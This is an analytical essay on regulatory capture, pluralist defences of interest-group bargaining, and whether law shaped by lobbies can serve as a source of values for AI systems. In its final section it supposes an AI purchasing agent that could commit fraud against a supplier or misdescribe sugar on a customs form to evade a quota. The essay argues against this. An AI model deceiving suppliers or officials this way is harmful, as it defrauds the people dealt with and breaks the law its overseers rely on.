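Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that American regulation already has many working defences against capture, including the courts, public comment and the press. Few cases of strong capture have been proven, but this doesn't show that the defences work. Industries may not have tried very hard, or researchers may have missed the cases where industries succeeded. To show that a defence works, researchers have to compare what agencies do with it and without it. Moss and Carpenter accept that research on prevention is still "at an early stage".

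| Remedy | Best evidence that it works | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded consumer advocates | Regulators' decisions before and after states created them | Moderate |
| Press attention | Legislators' votes before and after exposés | Moderate for legislators, weak for agencies |
| In-house expertise | Comparisons of a few agencies | Weak |
| Limits on later jobs | Studies of career incentives, seldom of the limits themselves | Weak |
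| White House review | Argument; some evidence that industry influences the reviewers | Unproven |
| Judicial review | Argument and individual cases | Unproven |
| Independent funding and protection from dismissal | Argument and individual cases | Unproven |

### Consumer advocates

If Olson's free-rider problem keeps households from paying for a lobby of their own, the government can tax them to fund one. Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have set up consumer advocates for utilities. These small public offices, typically with 10 to 15 staff, take part in the hearings where a state commission decides what an electricity company may charge. The advocate can examine the company's figures, bring expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission can't simply ignore the advocate, because it has to justify its decision from the evidence.

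Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied 1,349 of these rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. They looked mainly at the allowed return on equity, which is the profit a company may earn on its shareholders' investment. Commissions in states with an advocate set it about 0.45 percentage points lower. For the average company, with $1.75 billion of equity, that means:

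0.0045 × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million a year

An advocate's office cost only $1 million to $2 million a year to run. But the saving was about $6 a year per household, so no household would have hired the expert witnesses itself.

The study compared each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states can't explain the result. However, 12 of the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980 did so by 1984, which leaves at most four years of earlier data for each. Allowed returns later fell across the country, and although the study controlled for interest rates, other national changes could account for part of the effect.

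They also ran a test that used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states had an advocate. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. This test assumes that ombudsmen are linked to how a commission treats consumers only through the advocate. That is doubtful, because the researchers chose ombudsmen as a sign that a state favours consumers.

A lower return can also harm the public if it discourages companies from investing in the grid. But most estimates of the return investors need have been below what American regulators allow, so the advocates probably moved decisions towards the public interest.

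Companies can respond to a consumer advocate by avoiding rate reviews. A company was 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year if its state had an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that companies controlled their costs better or put off asking for increases, which would help customers. But a commission can change the allowed return only at a review. When interest rates are falling, as they mostly were after the mid-1980s, a company that avoids reviews keeps an old and generous return.

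The evidence from insurance is less precise. In *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, Daniel Schwarcz examined state programmes that give consumers a voice in insurance regulation, either through a government office or through a formal role for independent groups. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, report that he found considerable potential in several programmes and recommended combining the two most successful kinds. These judgements about how the programmes worked do not show how much they changed premiums. The offices also depend on political support. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the staff of a Texas review commission wanted to abolish the state's independent insurance advocate and move its work into the insurance department, but the commission declined.

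### White House review

Since 1981 most federal agencies have had to send important rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before publishing them. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, that OIRA should be harder to capture than an ordinary agency. An oil company deals with its own regulators constantly, so it gains a lot from good relations with them. OIRA reviews rules for every industry, so any one industry gains less from good relations with it. OIRA's staff also consult other agencies and compare each rule's costs and benefits. Livermore and Revesz call the case "compelling in theory" but offer no measured effect.

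Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, tested whether lobbying affects White House review of agency rules. They used software to compare the text agencies sent for review with the text they later published. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of 1,526 rules. On those rules, each additional industry-only meeting was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change in the text. Meetings with only public interest groups had no detectable effect.

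This gives some support to the objection that interest groups can capture reviewers too, but it is far from proof. The software measured how much a rule changed, not whom the changes helped. The result for public interest groups is also weak, because those groups lobbied without opposition in only a handful of cases (Haeder and Yackee, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, The Regulatory Review, 2020). Livermore and Revesz could still be right that industry has less influence over OIRA than over the agencies, but testing this would require measuring industry's influence over both in the same way.

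A clearer flaw, which Livermore and Revesz acknowledge, is that OIRA reviews the rules agencies write but almost never asks why they failed to write one. It therefore does little about corrosive capture, in which an industry wants weak rules or none. *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) proposes that OIRA also examine cases where agencies have rejected or ignored petitions for new rules.

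An industry can even use the review to stop a rule. Ketcham-Colwill (2015), in *Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review*, criticises OIRA for delaying rules indefinitely and lacking transparency. In January 2010 the EPA proposed a much tighter limit on ozone, a major part of smog. The White House blocked it in September 2011 after a review (Bubb and Warren, 2012). President Barack Obama said he wanted to spare a recovering economy the burden. That may have been his real reason, but industry also wanted the rule blocked.

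### Judicial review

Federal judges hold office for life and hear cases about every industry, so they have little reason to please any one of them. Elizabeth Magill argues that they can therefore protect the public by striking down captured decisions, especially those with weak evidence or reasoning behind them. But a court can act only after an agency has decided, and only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case. Companies can nearly always challenge a rule that regulates them. People who would benefit from a stricter rule often can't show the personal injury that courts require. (Elhauge doubts that courts would correct interest-group influence any better than legislatures do.)

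In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. This could help courts check a captured agency. In the Citibank case, for example, the Court had deferred to a regulator whose reading favoured the banks. But industries can also use the ruling to challenge strict rules, and they can afford more lawsuits. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

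### Expertise, funding and later jobs

Nolan McCarty studies regulators who have to rely on an industry for information because they don't understand it well enough themselves. Suppose a new financial product brings $10 billion of benefits a year and does $6 billion of harm, for a net gain of $4 billion. A ban would reduce the gain to zero. With only the industry's information, a regulator could prevent $2 billion of the harm, raising the net gain to $6 billion. With its own experts, it could prevent $4 billion, raising the gain to $8 billion. The weaker rule suits the industry, but it is still better for the public than a ban or no rule. McCarty proposes giving regulators training and careers that don't depend on the industry.

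That conclusion comes from a model, and the evidence from real agencies is thin. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three agencies with public health duties, including the FDA, were more independent of industry than the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers, and he attributed this partly to their scientific expertise. But gun owners are unusually well organised and Congress has restricted what the gun bureau can do, which may also explain the difference. In the electricity study, commissions with more staff did not set significantly lower returns. An industry can also hire an agency's experts away or fund the research they rely on.

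Whitehouse and Leach (2013), in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that agencies are more exposed to influence when they rely on industry for funds. The FDA has plenty of expertise but is exposed in this way, because drug companies provide much of its reviewing budget.

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal is not enough to limit capture. She said its designers should also consider who controls its budget, where its officials work after they leave, and whether it has conflicting duties. She draws on the history of particular agencies and does not measure the effect of each feature.

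Independent funding protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the yearly budget process, but not from a hostile director or a new law. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, so that banks couldn't lobby Congress every year to cut its budget. In February 2025, President Donald Trump's choice as acting director declined to request the next payment. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

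Limits on officials' later jobs are meant to stop them doing favours for future employers. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. They can still join the industry immediately and advise colleagues who do the lobbying, and some seem to keep their salaries just low enough to escape the limits. Most research measures how career prospects affect officials, not how the restrictions do. Its results also suggest that the effect of a ban may depend on the job. A ban might stop patent examiners from doing favours but remove a reason for fraud lawyers to be tough. An order by President Joe Biden required his appointees to accept longer limits, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

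### Press attention and disclosure

News stories can give voters information that, because of rational ignorance, they would not look for themselves. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales studied Congress in the early twentieth century and found that members were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after a magazine exposed a problem related to the bill. This evidence is useful because it compares legislators with their own earlier behaviour, but magazines may have chosen subjects that already worried the public.

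Moss and Mary Oey also described three cases in which poorly organised interests won after alarming stories in the press. In 1980, for example, Congress made the chemical industry help pay to clean up toxic waste, after reporters covered the buried chemicals at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Moss and Oey picked cases where these interests won, so we can't tell from their study how often press coverage fails.

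These studies are mostly about legislators. The best sign that publicity affects regulators is that mine inspectors become stricter after a well-publicised disaster, but this effect fades. An industry can often wait for reporters to lose interest, and few reporters cover topics such as sugar prices or routine patents at all.

Disclosure alone seems to do less. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered OIRA to publish a record of its meetings with outside groups. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, used these records to count who attended. It found that even with disclosure, industry supplied 65 per cent of the participants and public interest groups 12 per cent.

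### Three rules that powerful industries opposed

In *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008), Steven Croley examined three cases from the Clinton years in which agencies acted against powerful industries. He gave much of the credit to administrative procedure, because the public comment process helps public interest groups follow what agencies are doing and gives officials evidence and support they can use to resist Congress. By contrast, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast had argued in 1987 that legislators impose these procedures to control agencies.

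The rules had very different histories after they were adopted:

- **Ozone and fine particles.** The EPA tightened its limits on both in 1997. The American Trucking Associations and other industry groups sued, but in 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's refusal to consider costs when setting the limits. The EPA later tightened both limits further, although in November 2025 it asked a court to cancel the latest change for particles.
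- **Tobacco.** In 1996 the FDA restricted the sale and marketing of cigarettes to young people. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009 and told the FDA to reissue most of the restrictions.
- **Roadless forests.** In January 2001 the Forest Service banned most road building and logging on 58.5 million acres. The next administration replaced the rule in 2005, but courts restored it. In 2025 the Trump administration began the process of repealing it.

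Public comment can't fully explain these victories, because agencies also took comments on the many rules that moved towards what business wanted. Presidential support was less common, and Clinton backed all three rules. The courts protected two of them but struck down the tobacco rule, which lacked the clear basis in existing law that the air rule had. Croley chose only cases in which agencies had stood up to industry.

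### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress tried to protect many agencies from political pressure by putting them under commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while her case continued (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

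The loss of agencies' independence from the president may matter less for capture than it first appears. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) argued that such independence often makes an agency more obedient to Congress. The Interstate Commerce Commission was independent but still sheltered truckers from competition for decades, until presidents appointed reformers to it.

But presidential control helps the public only when the president wants to resist the industry. An industry that wants lenient treatment from a commission may now need only the president's support, whereas it used to need a majority of members, who served long and overlapping terms. In February 2025, Trump also ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to OIRA. The order extends the review Livermore and Revesz favour, but it also gives the White House another way to stop a rule.

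The ruling may also weaken in-house expertise. The Court left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this could affect job security in the civil service. Experts who can be fired for unwelcome advice are less able to check an industry that has the president's support.

Congress could still require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or to reach decisions by more than a simple majority. If a five-member commission needed four votes, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. But two members could then block any new rule, which would suit an industry that opposed new rules.

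## Is bargaining among interest groups a legitimate way to make law?

People who want to limit capture usually assume that organised influence is a fault. Pluralists think that bargaining among groups can produce legitimate laws even when it favours a minority. If they are right, proof that the producers got their import limit by lobbying is not enough to condemn it.

### Madison's fear of majorities

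Pluralists often trace their view to James Madison, although he regarded interest groups as a disease. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought the most common cause of faction was the unequal distribution of property. He argued that a government could remove the causes only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so it had to control the effects.

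One of Madison's examples in Federalist No. 10 was whether to restrict foreign manufactures. He expected landowners and manufacturers to answer differently, and probably neither to decide "with a sole regard to justice and the public good." He thought legislators would do no better, because they belonged to the interests they were judging.

Madison worried less about minority factions than majority ones, since the majority could vote a minority down. His remedy for majority factions was a large country, which would contain so many interests that a majority would seldom share one. If a majority did share one, its members would find it hard to discover their strength and act together.

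That remedy has a drawback, which Olson made clear. The size that stops an oppressive majority from organising also stops 120 million households from organising against the import limit. They can still vote, but this protects them only if they know about the limit and care enough to base their vote on it.

### The pluralist defence

Twentieth-century pluralists were much friendlier to interest groups. They pointed out that groups give legislators information. A legislator who has never run a dairy may not know what a milk rule will do until farmers explain it, and rival groups then have a reason to supply what the farmers leave out.

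Bargaining among interest groups also reflects how strongly people care, which voting does not. Suppose a new road would save 100,000 drivers $50 worth of time a year each, but cost 1,000 households beside it $20,000 a year each in noise and lost property value. The drivers would win a vote by 100 to one, although they would gain $5 million a year and the households would lose $20 million. If the households organise and stop the road, they prevent a net loss of $15 million a year. Elhauge gives the example of a racist majority that would get mild satisfaction from a law oppressing a minority. If the minority is better organised and so blocks the law, few people would call its influence excessive.

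The pluralists' remaining claim is that no single group wins everywhere. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), described interest groups as people with shared attitudes who make claims on other groups. He thought two things restrained them. First, most people belong to several groups, so a union that demands too much will annoy members who are also taxpayers or churchgoers. Second, latent groups, people with a common interest who have not organised, would do so if somebody seriously threatened that interest, and politicians take account of them in advance.

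Robert Dahl developed the argument in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, explains that Dahl used "polyarchy" for real democracies, which fall short of the ideal. In Dahl's view, elections and party competition increase the number and variety of minorities whose wishes leaders have to consider, but they do not produce majority rule. Polyarchy is therefore government by many minorities, rather than by a single one as in a dictatorship. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* describes the aim as preventing anyone from having unchecked power, and notes that Dahl owed this aim to Madison, whose system he rejected.

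Dahl looked for evidence in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he traced decisions about party nominations, public schools and the rebuilding of the city centre, and found that different people influenced each. Few apart from the mayors were powerful in more than one area. He also described how residents of a working-class neighbourhood, who normally took little part in politics, organised to stop a builder from putting up cheap metal houses there, then went back to their private lives once the danger had passed.

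The metal houses are a good example of a latent group, but the residents lived close together and each had a home to protect. The sociologist William Domhoff re-examined the city's records in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and argued that business leaders and Yale University had shaped the rebuilding plans before the mayor adopted them. If so, Dahl's account starts too late to include their influence. In national politics, Ross's dissertation on interest groups and House committees between 1945 and 1960 also found that his data did not fit the pluralist idea of constant competition among shifting alliances.

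Dahl claimed less than many summaries suggest. He wrote that any "active and legitimate group" would probably make itself heard at some stage. He accepted that inactive groups might have no say, including those that intimidation or the law had made inactive, such as Black Americans in the South. He later asked whether anybody with democratic beliefs could be satisfied with American politics "simply because it is not an oligarchy."

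### Who is missing from the bargain

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the groups active in politics do not represent everybody. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960) he reported that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in an index of American lobbies from the late 1940s represented business. MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider* quotes his best-known line, that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent." Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady drew on that line for the title of *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012). According to Boston College, they found that the class bias had persisted among both individuals who take part in politics and organised interests in Washington.

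Schattschneider meant his book as a defence of political parties, as *E. E. Schattschneider* explains, and he did not conclude that democracy was hopeless. A party needs millions of votes, so it has a reason to turn a private deal into a public fight and bring in people the groups have left out.

Olson denied that latent groups could make up for the lack of organised ones. If free riding prevents a large group from organising, its threat to organise is not credible, and politicians can safely ignore it. American shoppers have paid high sugar prices for decades without becoming the kind of group Truman described. Overlapping memberships offer little more protection. Each producer who benefits from the import limit loses $10 as a consumer but gains $1 million as a producer.

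Charles Lindblom, Dahl's former co-author, thought business had a "privileged position" that other groups could not overcome by organising better. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that governments depend on firms to invest and create jobs, and that officials lose elections when firms stop doing so. Officials therefore look after business without waiting for lobbyists to ask.

David Vogel replied in the 1980s that American business had lost a series of fights over pollution, product safety and working conditions shortly before Lindblom's book appeared. An official who worries about jobs may also be doing what voters want. Lindblom's argument is most troubling when a company warns that a rule will close its factory and outsiders can't tell whether it is bluffing. The company then has influence that a consumer group with the same number of lobbyists would lack.

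### Does political competition punish waste?

The economist Donald Wittman went further than the pluralists in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), arguing that democratic politics is about as efficient as a market, and for similar reasons. A politician who wastes voters' money gives a rival the chance to offer them a better deal, just as an overpriced shop attracts competitors. Voters do not have to study every law, because opponents and journalists have reasons to expose bad ones. Voters who know that politicians favour their donors can also discount what those politicians tell them. Becker had found a tendency towards efficiency in the contest between pressure groups, but Wittman relied more on elections.

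A challenger who promises to repeal the import limit offers each household only $10 a year. The challenger has a better chance by promising to repeal 200 similar favours at once, worth $2,000 a year to each household, but that gives 200 organised groups a reason to oppose the package together. The tax reform of 1986, which was roughly this kind of package, passed but did not last.

The main objection to Wittman is that voters cannot punish what they do not see, such as the cost of the sugar programme. General suspicion is a poor substitute for knowledge, because if voters assume that every legislator does secret favours, they will penalise the honest ones too, and legislators will win no votes by being honest.

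Wittman's challenge is still useful because critics who call a policy wasteful must explain why no political rival has exposed the waste. Hidden costs are a good explanation for sugar policy but a weaker one for farm payments, which appear in the federal budget.

### Sunstein's demand for public reasons

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, objected to bargaining even when every group is represented. In two articles, *Naked Preferences and the Constitution* (1984) and *Interest Groups in American Public Law* (1985), he drew on the republican tradition, an old ideal of self-government unrelated to the US Republican Party. In this tradition, lawmakers should deliberate about the common good and be willing to change their minds, instead of treating every group's wishes as fixed and adding them up. A law needs a public reason, one that goes beyond the winners' wishes. Sunstein called a law a "naked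 preference" if it benefits a group only because that group had the power to get it passed, and he wanted courts to strike such laws down.

By this standard, the fact that the producers had enough support cannot justify the import limit. A claim that the country needs their product in wartime might justify it, and people can check that claim by asking whether the army uses the product and whether a stockpile would be cheaper.

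But lobbyists can always offer a public-interest reason for a law. In 1923 Congress banned interstate trade in "filled milk", in which cheap vegetable oil replaced the butterfat. The dairy industry had campaigned for the ban, but Congress said it was protecting consumers' health and preventing fraud, and in 1938 the Supreme Court accepted that explanation. Peter Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, repeats a warning from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey that even the most venal law is likely to have a public-interest "fig leaf". Requiring such reasons therefore helps only if somebody has the time, knowledge and authority to test them.

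### How much influence is too much?

Elhauge thinks Sunstein and the economists share a deeper problem. Calling a group's influence excessive requires a baseline, a view of how much influence the group ought to have. Interest-group theory predicts which groups will be powerful but does not supply a baseline, so critics have to bring one from elsewhere, often without noticing.

Economists tend to compare a group's influence with its financial stake. They call a minimum price for farmers' crops a victory for special interests, because consumers lose more than farmers gain. They do not say the same of a law against price-fixing, although it also transfers money from one group to another. But this comparison amounts to condemning inefficient laws, and an economist could ask whether a law is efficient without discussing influence.

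People can agree about how well each interest group is organised and still disagree about which one captured the law. Suppose landlords, who are better organised than tenants, persuade a city to repeal its rent controls. A critic may say that the landlords captured the city council. An economist may answer that sitting tenants had captured it first, at the expense of people who had not yet found a flat. Elhauge argues that choosing between these accounts depends on whether rent control is a good policy. He argues that Sunstein likewise needs a theory of just distribution to tell naked preferences from legitimate help, and that Sunstein's implicit standard seems to be greater equality.

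Kahn adds that writers on public choice have never adequately defined "the public interest", and that they treat new regulation as a sign of group influence but seldom ask who benefits when government does nothing. Yet groups also lobby to prevent or weaken rules, as the cotton and textile industries did with safety standards for flammable fabrics.

Elhauge is right that the word "excessive" implies an unstated value judgement. But a critic can state that judgement openly, and some laws do badly by several standards. The import limit wastes $200 million, harms 120,000 households for every producer it helps, and increases inequality if the producers are richer than the average household. This is not conclusive, since Elhauge notes that parts of the American social security system arguably fail all three tests and remain popular. But a defender of the import limit would have to say what other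 value it serves.

Elhauge also sketches a baseline that favours the pluralists, in which a group's effort is taken as the measure of how much it cares. He thinks this may be no rougher than the way markets measure what people want, since markets give more weight to rich people, who can pay more. Free riding weakens this comparison. A household can benefit from a campaign against the import limit without contributing to it, so its silence is very little evidence of what it wants, whereas a shopper who refuses to pay for bread goes without it.

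### Why judges may not do better

A fault in the political process would not by itself justify giving judges more power to correct it. Elhauge points out that a favourable court ruling is a collective good too, so the groups that can pay for a lobby can also pay for a series of lawsuits. An essay in The American Prospect makes the same argument about trade associations, which can pool their members' money to challenge a legal rule repeatedly.

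Some economists had hoped that judge-made law would improve automatically, because wasteful rules do more harm and so provoke more lawsuits. Paul Rubin, who first set out this theory, later accepted that free riding undermines it, since those with the most at stake may be too scattered to sue. Class actions, in which one case covers many people and the lawyers take a fee from the award, solve part of the problem, but the lawyers carry the risk. Elhauge mentions the case over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, in which five lawyers had to put up over $2 million of their own.

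He also uses some invented figures to show that fairly good judges could make the law worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 statutes are good and that judges reach the right answer 60 per cent of the time. They will strike down 12 of the 20 bad statutes, but also 32 of the 80 good ones:

good results before review = 80

good results after review = 48 good statutes kept + 12 bad statutes struck down = 60

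Nobody knows the real percentages. The example shows only that people who want judges to intervene have to compare courts with legislatures, rather than just point out legislatures' faults.

### Two bargains

In 1986 the EPA invited stove makers, state officials, and environmental and consumer groups to negotiate limits on smoke from new wood stoves. The makers wanted a single national standard instead of a different one in each state, while the environmentalists wanted cleaner air without years of lawsuits. They reached a deal, and the agency issued its rule in 1988. Each participant had something to offer, and any of them could have refused and gone to court.

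The American tariff of 1930, which Schattschneider studied in *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935), came from a very different bargain. Producers of all kinds asked congressional committees for protection from imports and rarely opposed one another's requests. Each accepted more expensive supplies in return for a tariff of its own. Consumers, who would pay for all of it, hardly appeared before the committees.

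Suppose that ten industries each want an import limit like the one in the running example, and agree to support one another. Together they gain $10 billion, and households lose $12 billion, or $100 per household. Everyone involved in the bargaining agrees to the deal, but only because households are not involved. A representative with the power to bargain for them would demand at least $1.2 billion in return for each limit, and no industry would pay that for something worth $1 billion.

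A bargain that starts from an unfair position is unfair even if everyone affected takes part. If one limit is already in force, households could offer the producers $1.08 billion a year to give it up. Each household would pay $9 instead of losing $10, and each producer would receive $1.08 million instead of gaining $1 million. Everybody would be better off, but the households would be paying to get rid of a rule that may never have been justified. The essay in The American Prospect argues that paying monopolists to surrender their advantage is not socially defensible, even if the result is efficient.

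The wood-stove rule also drew criticism from the law professor William Funk, who argued that the negotiators had agreed to things the Clean Air Act did not permit. An agreement among the negotiating groups cannot replace limits that an elected legislature has set for everyone.

These cases suggest four conditions for a fair bargain:

- Everyone who will bear a substantial cost has a representative with enough money and information to object.
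- The terms and the likely costs are public, so that people outside the room can check them.
- The bargain stays within rights and laws that the participants have no authority to trade away.
- The starting point is open to challenge, especially if an earlier one-sided bargain produced it.

The wood-stove negotiation met most of these conditions, while the 1930 tariff met few. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had proposed protecting people who pay with a strict rule that government spending needs unanimous consent. Olson thought this might have made policy more economical and perhaps more peaceful. A similar rule for trade laws would stop a new import limit, but it would also let a single producer veto the repeal of an old one.

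### Lobbying in recent political philosophy

Philosophers who think democracy should rest on public discussion used to be suspicious of bargaining. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), Jane Mansbridge and eight colleagues argued that people have to state their own interests before anyone can work out what is fair or what the common good includes. They accepted negotiation if the participants respect one another as equals and do not use threats to get their way. Lindblom's argument implies that threats are hard to rule out, because a company that can move its factory abroad holds a threat over the other side even if nobody mentions it.

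Samuel Bagg is less hopeful about equal discussion. In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024) he argues that democracy is valuable mainly because it makes the state harder for any group to capture. He wants to help poor and scattered people build organisations of their own, such as unions, that can resist wealthy interests. He therefore treats organised pressure as part of the remedy when it comes from people who have had too little power. This is close to what pluralists wanted, but Bagg does not expect such groups to form by themselves.

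Alexander Guerrero doubts that elections can prevent capture, because voters know too little to hold representatives to account. In *Lottocracy* (2024) he proposes replacing elected legislatures with panels of citizens chosen by lottery, each of which would work on one area of policy for several years. Citizens on the trade panel would no longer have a reason to stay ignorant about the import limit, because they would be paid to study it and their votes would decide it. The producers could still supply most of the panel's experts, and they would know whom they had to persuade.

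## Does interest-group influence disqualify law as a source of values for AI?

AI developers have to decide what a system should refuse to do and whose interests it should consider. Supporters of legal alignment want to base part of that decision on law. If organised groups often get the laws they want, a system that learns from law may learn those groups' priorities and treat them as everyone's.

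### What the proposals use law for

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that AI should learn society's values from "democratically endorsed law". A company that tries to build ethics into its system must choose among rival theories, and the people affected never agreed to its choice. Law comes from institutions that most people accept, and legislatures can revise it as opinions change. Nay admits that law reflects political power and that special interests influence it, but he calls legislation "largely reflective of citizen beliefs" because legislators who defy public opinion risk their jobs. He ranks polls second because they cover only mainstream issues and the answers depend on the wording.

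Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, treats democratic law as essentially the same thing as the ethics most people share. He claims that a minority, however powerful, "cannot game laws to achieve selfish ends."

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) focus more on obedience in *Law-Following AI*. They discuss AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Such agents could also commit crimes that people commit with computers, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design them to obey the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that, under this proposal, agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. The duties need not cover every law. In a comment on *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), his early version of the idea, O'Keefe wrote that following all laws seemed "both hard and unnecessary."

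In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system should at least comply with appropriate laws, but that other methods have to supply the rest of its values. They would also borrow judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules, and legal concepts such as an agent's duty to stay within the authority it was given. Interest-group influence is mainly a problem for the content of the rules. A lobby can get a tariff from Congress, but it is much less likely to rewrite the general duties of agents, which apply to every trade.

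### The objection, step by step

The objection from public choice theory can be set out as four premises and two conclusions:

1. Organised groups shape legislation.
2. Their influence often makes laws differ from what the public values.
3. Nobody can reliably tell which laws they have changed.
4. Law is therefore an unreliable record of public values.
5. A source of values for AI has to be a reliable record of public values.
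6. Law is therefore unfit as a source of values for AI.

Johnston denies premise 1, that organised groups shape legislation. The sugar programme alone shows that he is wrong about existing law, and he also lists corruption and "susceptibility to gaming" among the faults of legal systems. He may mean only that nobody could game a law that most of the people affected had knowingly accepted, but an AI system has to work with existing statutes.

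Nay accepts premise 1 but denies premise 2, that interest-group influence often makes law diverge from public values. He argues that legislators fear the voters, but the evidence for this is weak. Matsusaka found that legislators voted with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time, and no more often when their seats were competitive. Voters also can't punish a legislator for a law they have never heard of. Still, 66 per cent is better than chance, and the better-funded side in lobbying fights often loses. Premise 2 is true of some areas of law, but nobody has measured how much of the law it covers.

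Premise 3, that nobody can tell which laws organised groups have changed, is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the objection. Public choice theorists predict that organised groups will do best when the beneficiaries are few and the costs are hard to see and fall on no organised opponent. If they are right, these conditions help to identify the suspect laws; otherwise, premise 1 loses much of its support.

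O'Keefe, Kolt and their colleagues can deny premise 5, because a law can be worth obeying even if it is a poor record of what people value. Nay has another answer to the same premise, which is that law only has to be better than the alternatives. (Pluralists would add that a bargain among groups can be legitimate. That may be a reason to obey the resulting law, but it doesn't show that the public shares the winners' aims.)

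### A fraud statute and a sugar quota

Obeying a law is different from reading it to infer what people value. Suppose a candy maker uses an AI agent to buy ingredients. The agent could get better terms by lying to a supplier about the company's finances, which would be fraud. It could also import 100,000 pounds of sugar above the quota. The duty would be about 15 cents a pound, or $15,000, and to avoid it the agent would have to describe the sugar as something else on the customs form.

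The agent should obey both laws. The sugar quota mainly serves growers, but evading it would mean deceiving officials and gaining an unfair advantage over competitors who pay, and it would leave the quota in force. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend lawfulness in this limited sense. They value predictable rules that apply to everyone and want AI systems not to fabricate evidence or help with bribes, but they don't claim that every statute is just.

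A commenter on O'Keefe's post objected that good laws add nothing, since an AI that follows human preferences would do what those laws require anyway. But the person giving the instructions may want to break the law. A manufacturer, for example, might be happy for its agent to lie to a supplier. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments give agents power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

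Now suppose that another AI system advises a government on food policy, and reads statutes to learn what people value. A law is good evidence of public support only if it would probably not exist without that support. Let s be the chance that the law exists if the public supports its aim, and t the chance that it exists if the public does not. If the system starts out thinking that support and opposition are equally likely, then:

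chance that the public supports the aim = s ÷ (s + t)

For a ban on fraud, suppose s is 90 per cent and t is 10 per cent. For the sugar quota, suppose growers can usually get their way whatever the public thinks, so s is 60 per cent and t is 50 per cent:

fraud: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent

sugar: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55 per cent

These figures are invented, but they show how interest-group influence can make a law weaker evidence of what people value. The ban on fraud is strong evidence that people value honest dealing, while the quota hardly changes the system's starting estimate of 50 per cent. An adviser that gave both laws equal weight would conclude that Americans want to pay more for sugar, even though most of them don't know they already pay more.

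Interest-group influence also does some harm when an AI treats law only as a constraint. If an industry has blocked a safety rule, the legal minimum is too weak. If a profession has restricted who may do its work, an obedient AI will help keep out competitors, perhaps including AI systems that could do the work well. Kolt and colleagues add that legislators wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement. Suppose a needless licensing rule bars 1,000 hair braiders from working, and half of them ignore it. If customers start booking through AI agents that obey every rule, the 500 who kept working will lose those customers too.

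### Which areas of law are better evidence

The table uses the evidence about lawmaking to rate several areas of law. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how closely each area matches public values.

| Area of law | As evidence of what people value | Main problem with obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, theft and fraud | Good for the basic bans, weaker for penalties and exemptions | Rigid obedience can do harm in an emergency |
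| Contracts and negligence | Fairly good, because most people could be on either side of a dispute | Some rules depend on human ideas such as intent |
| Broad-interest laws | Good, if they passed against organised opposition | The final rule may be weaker than the public wants |
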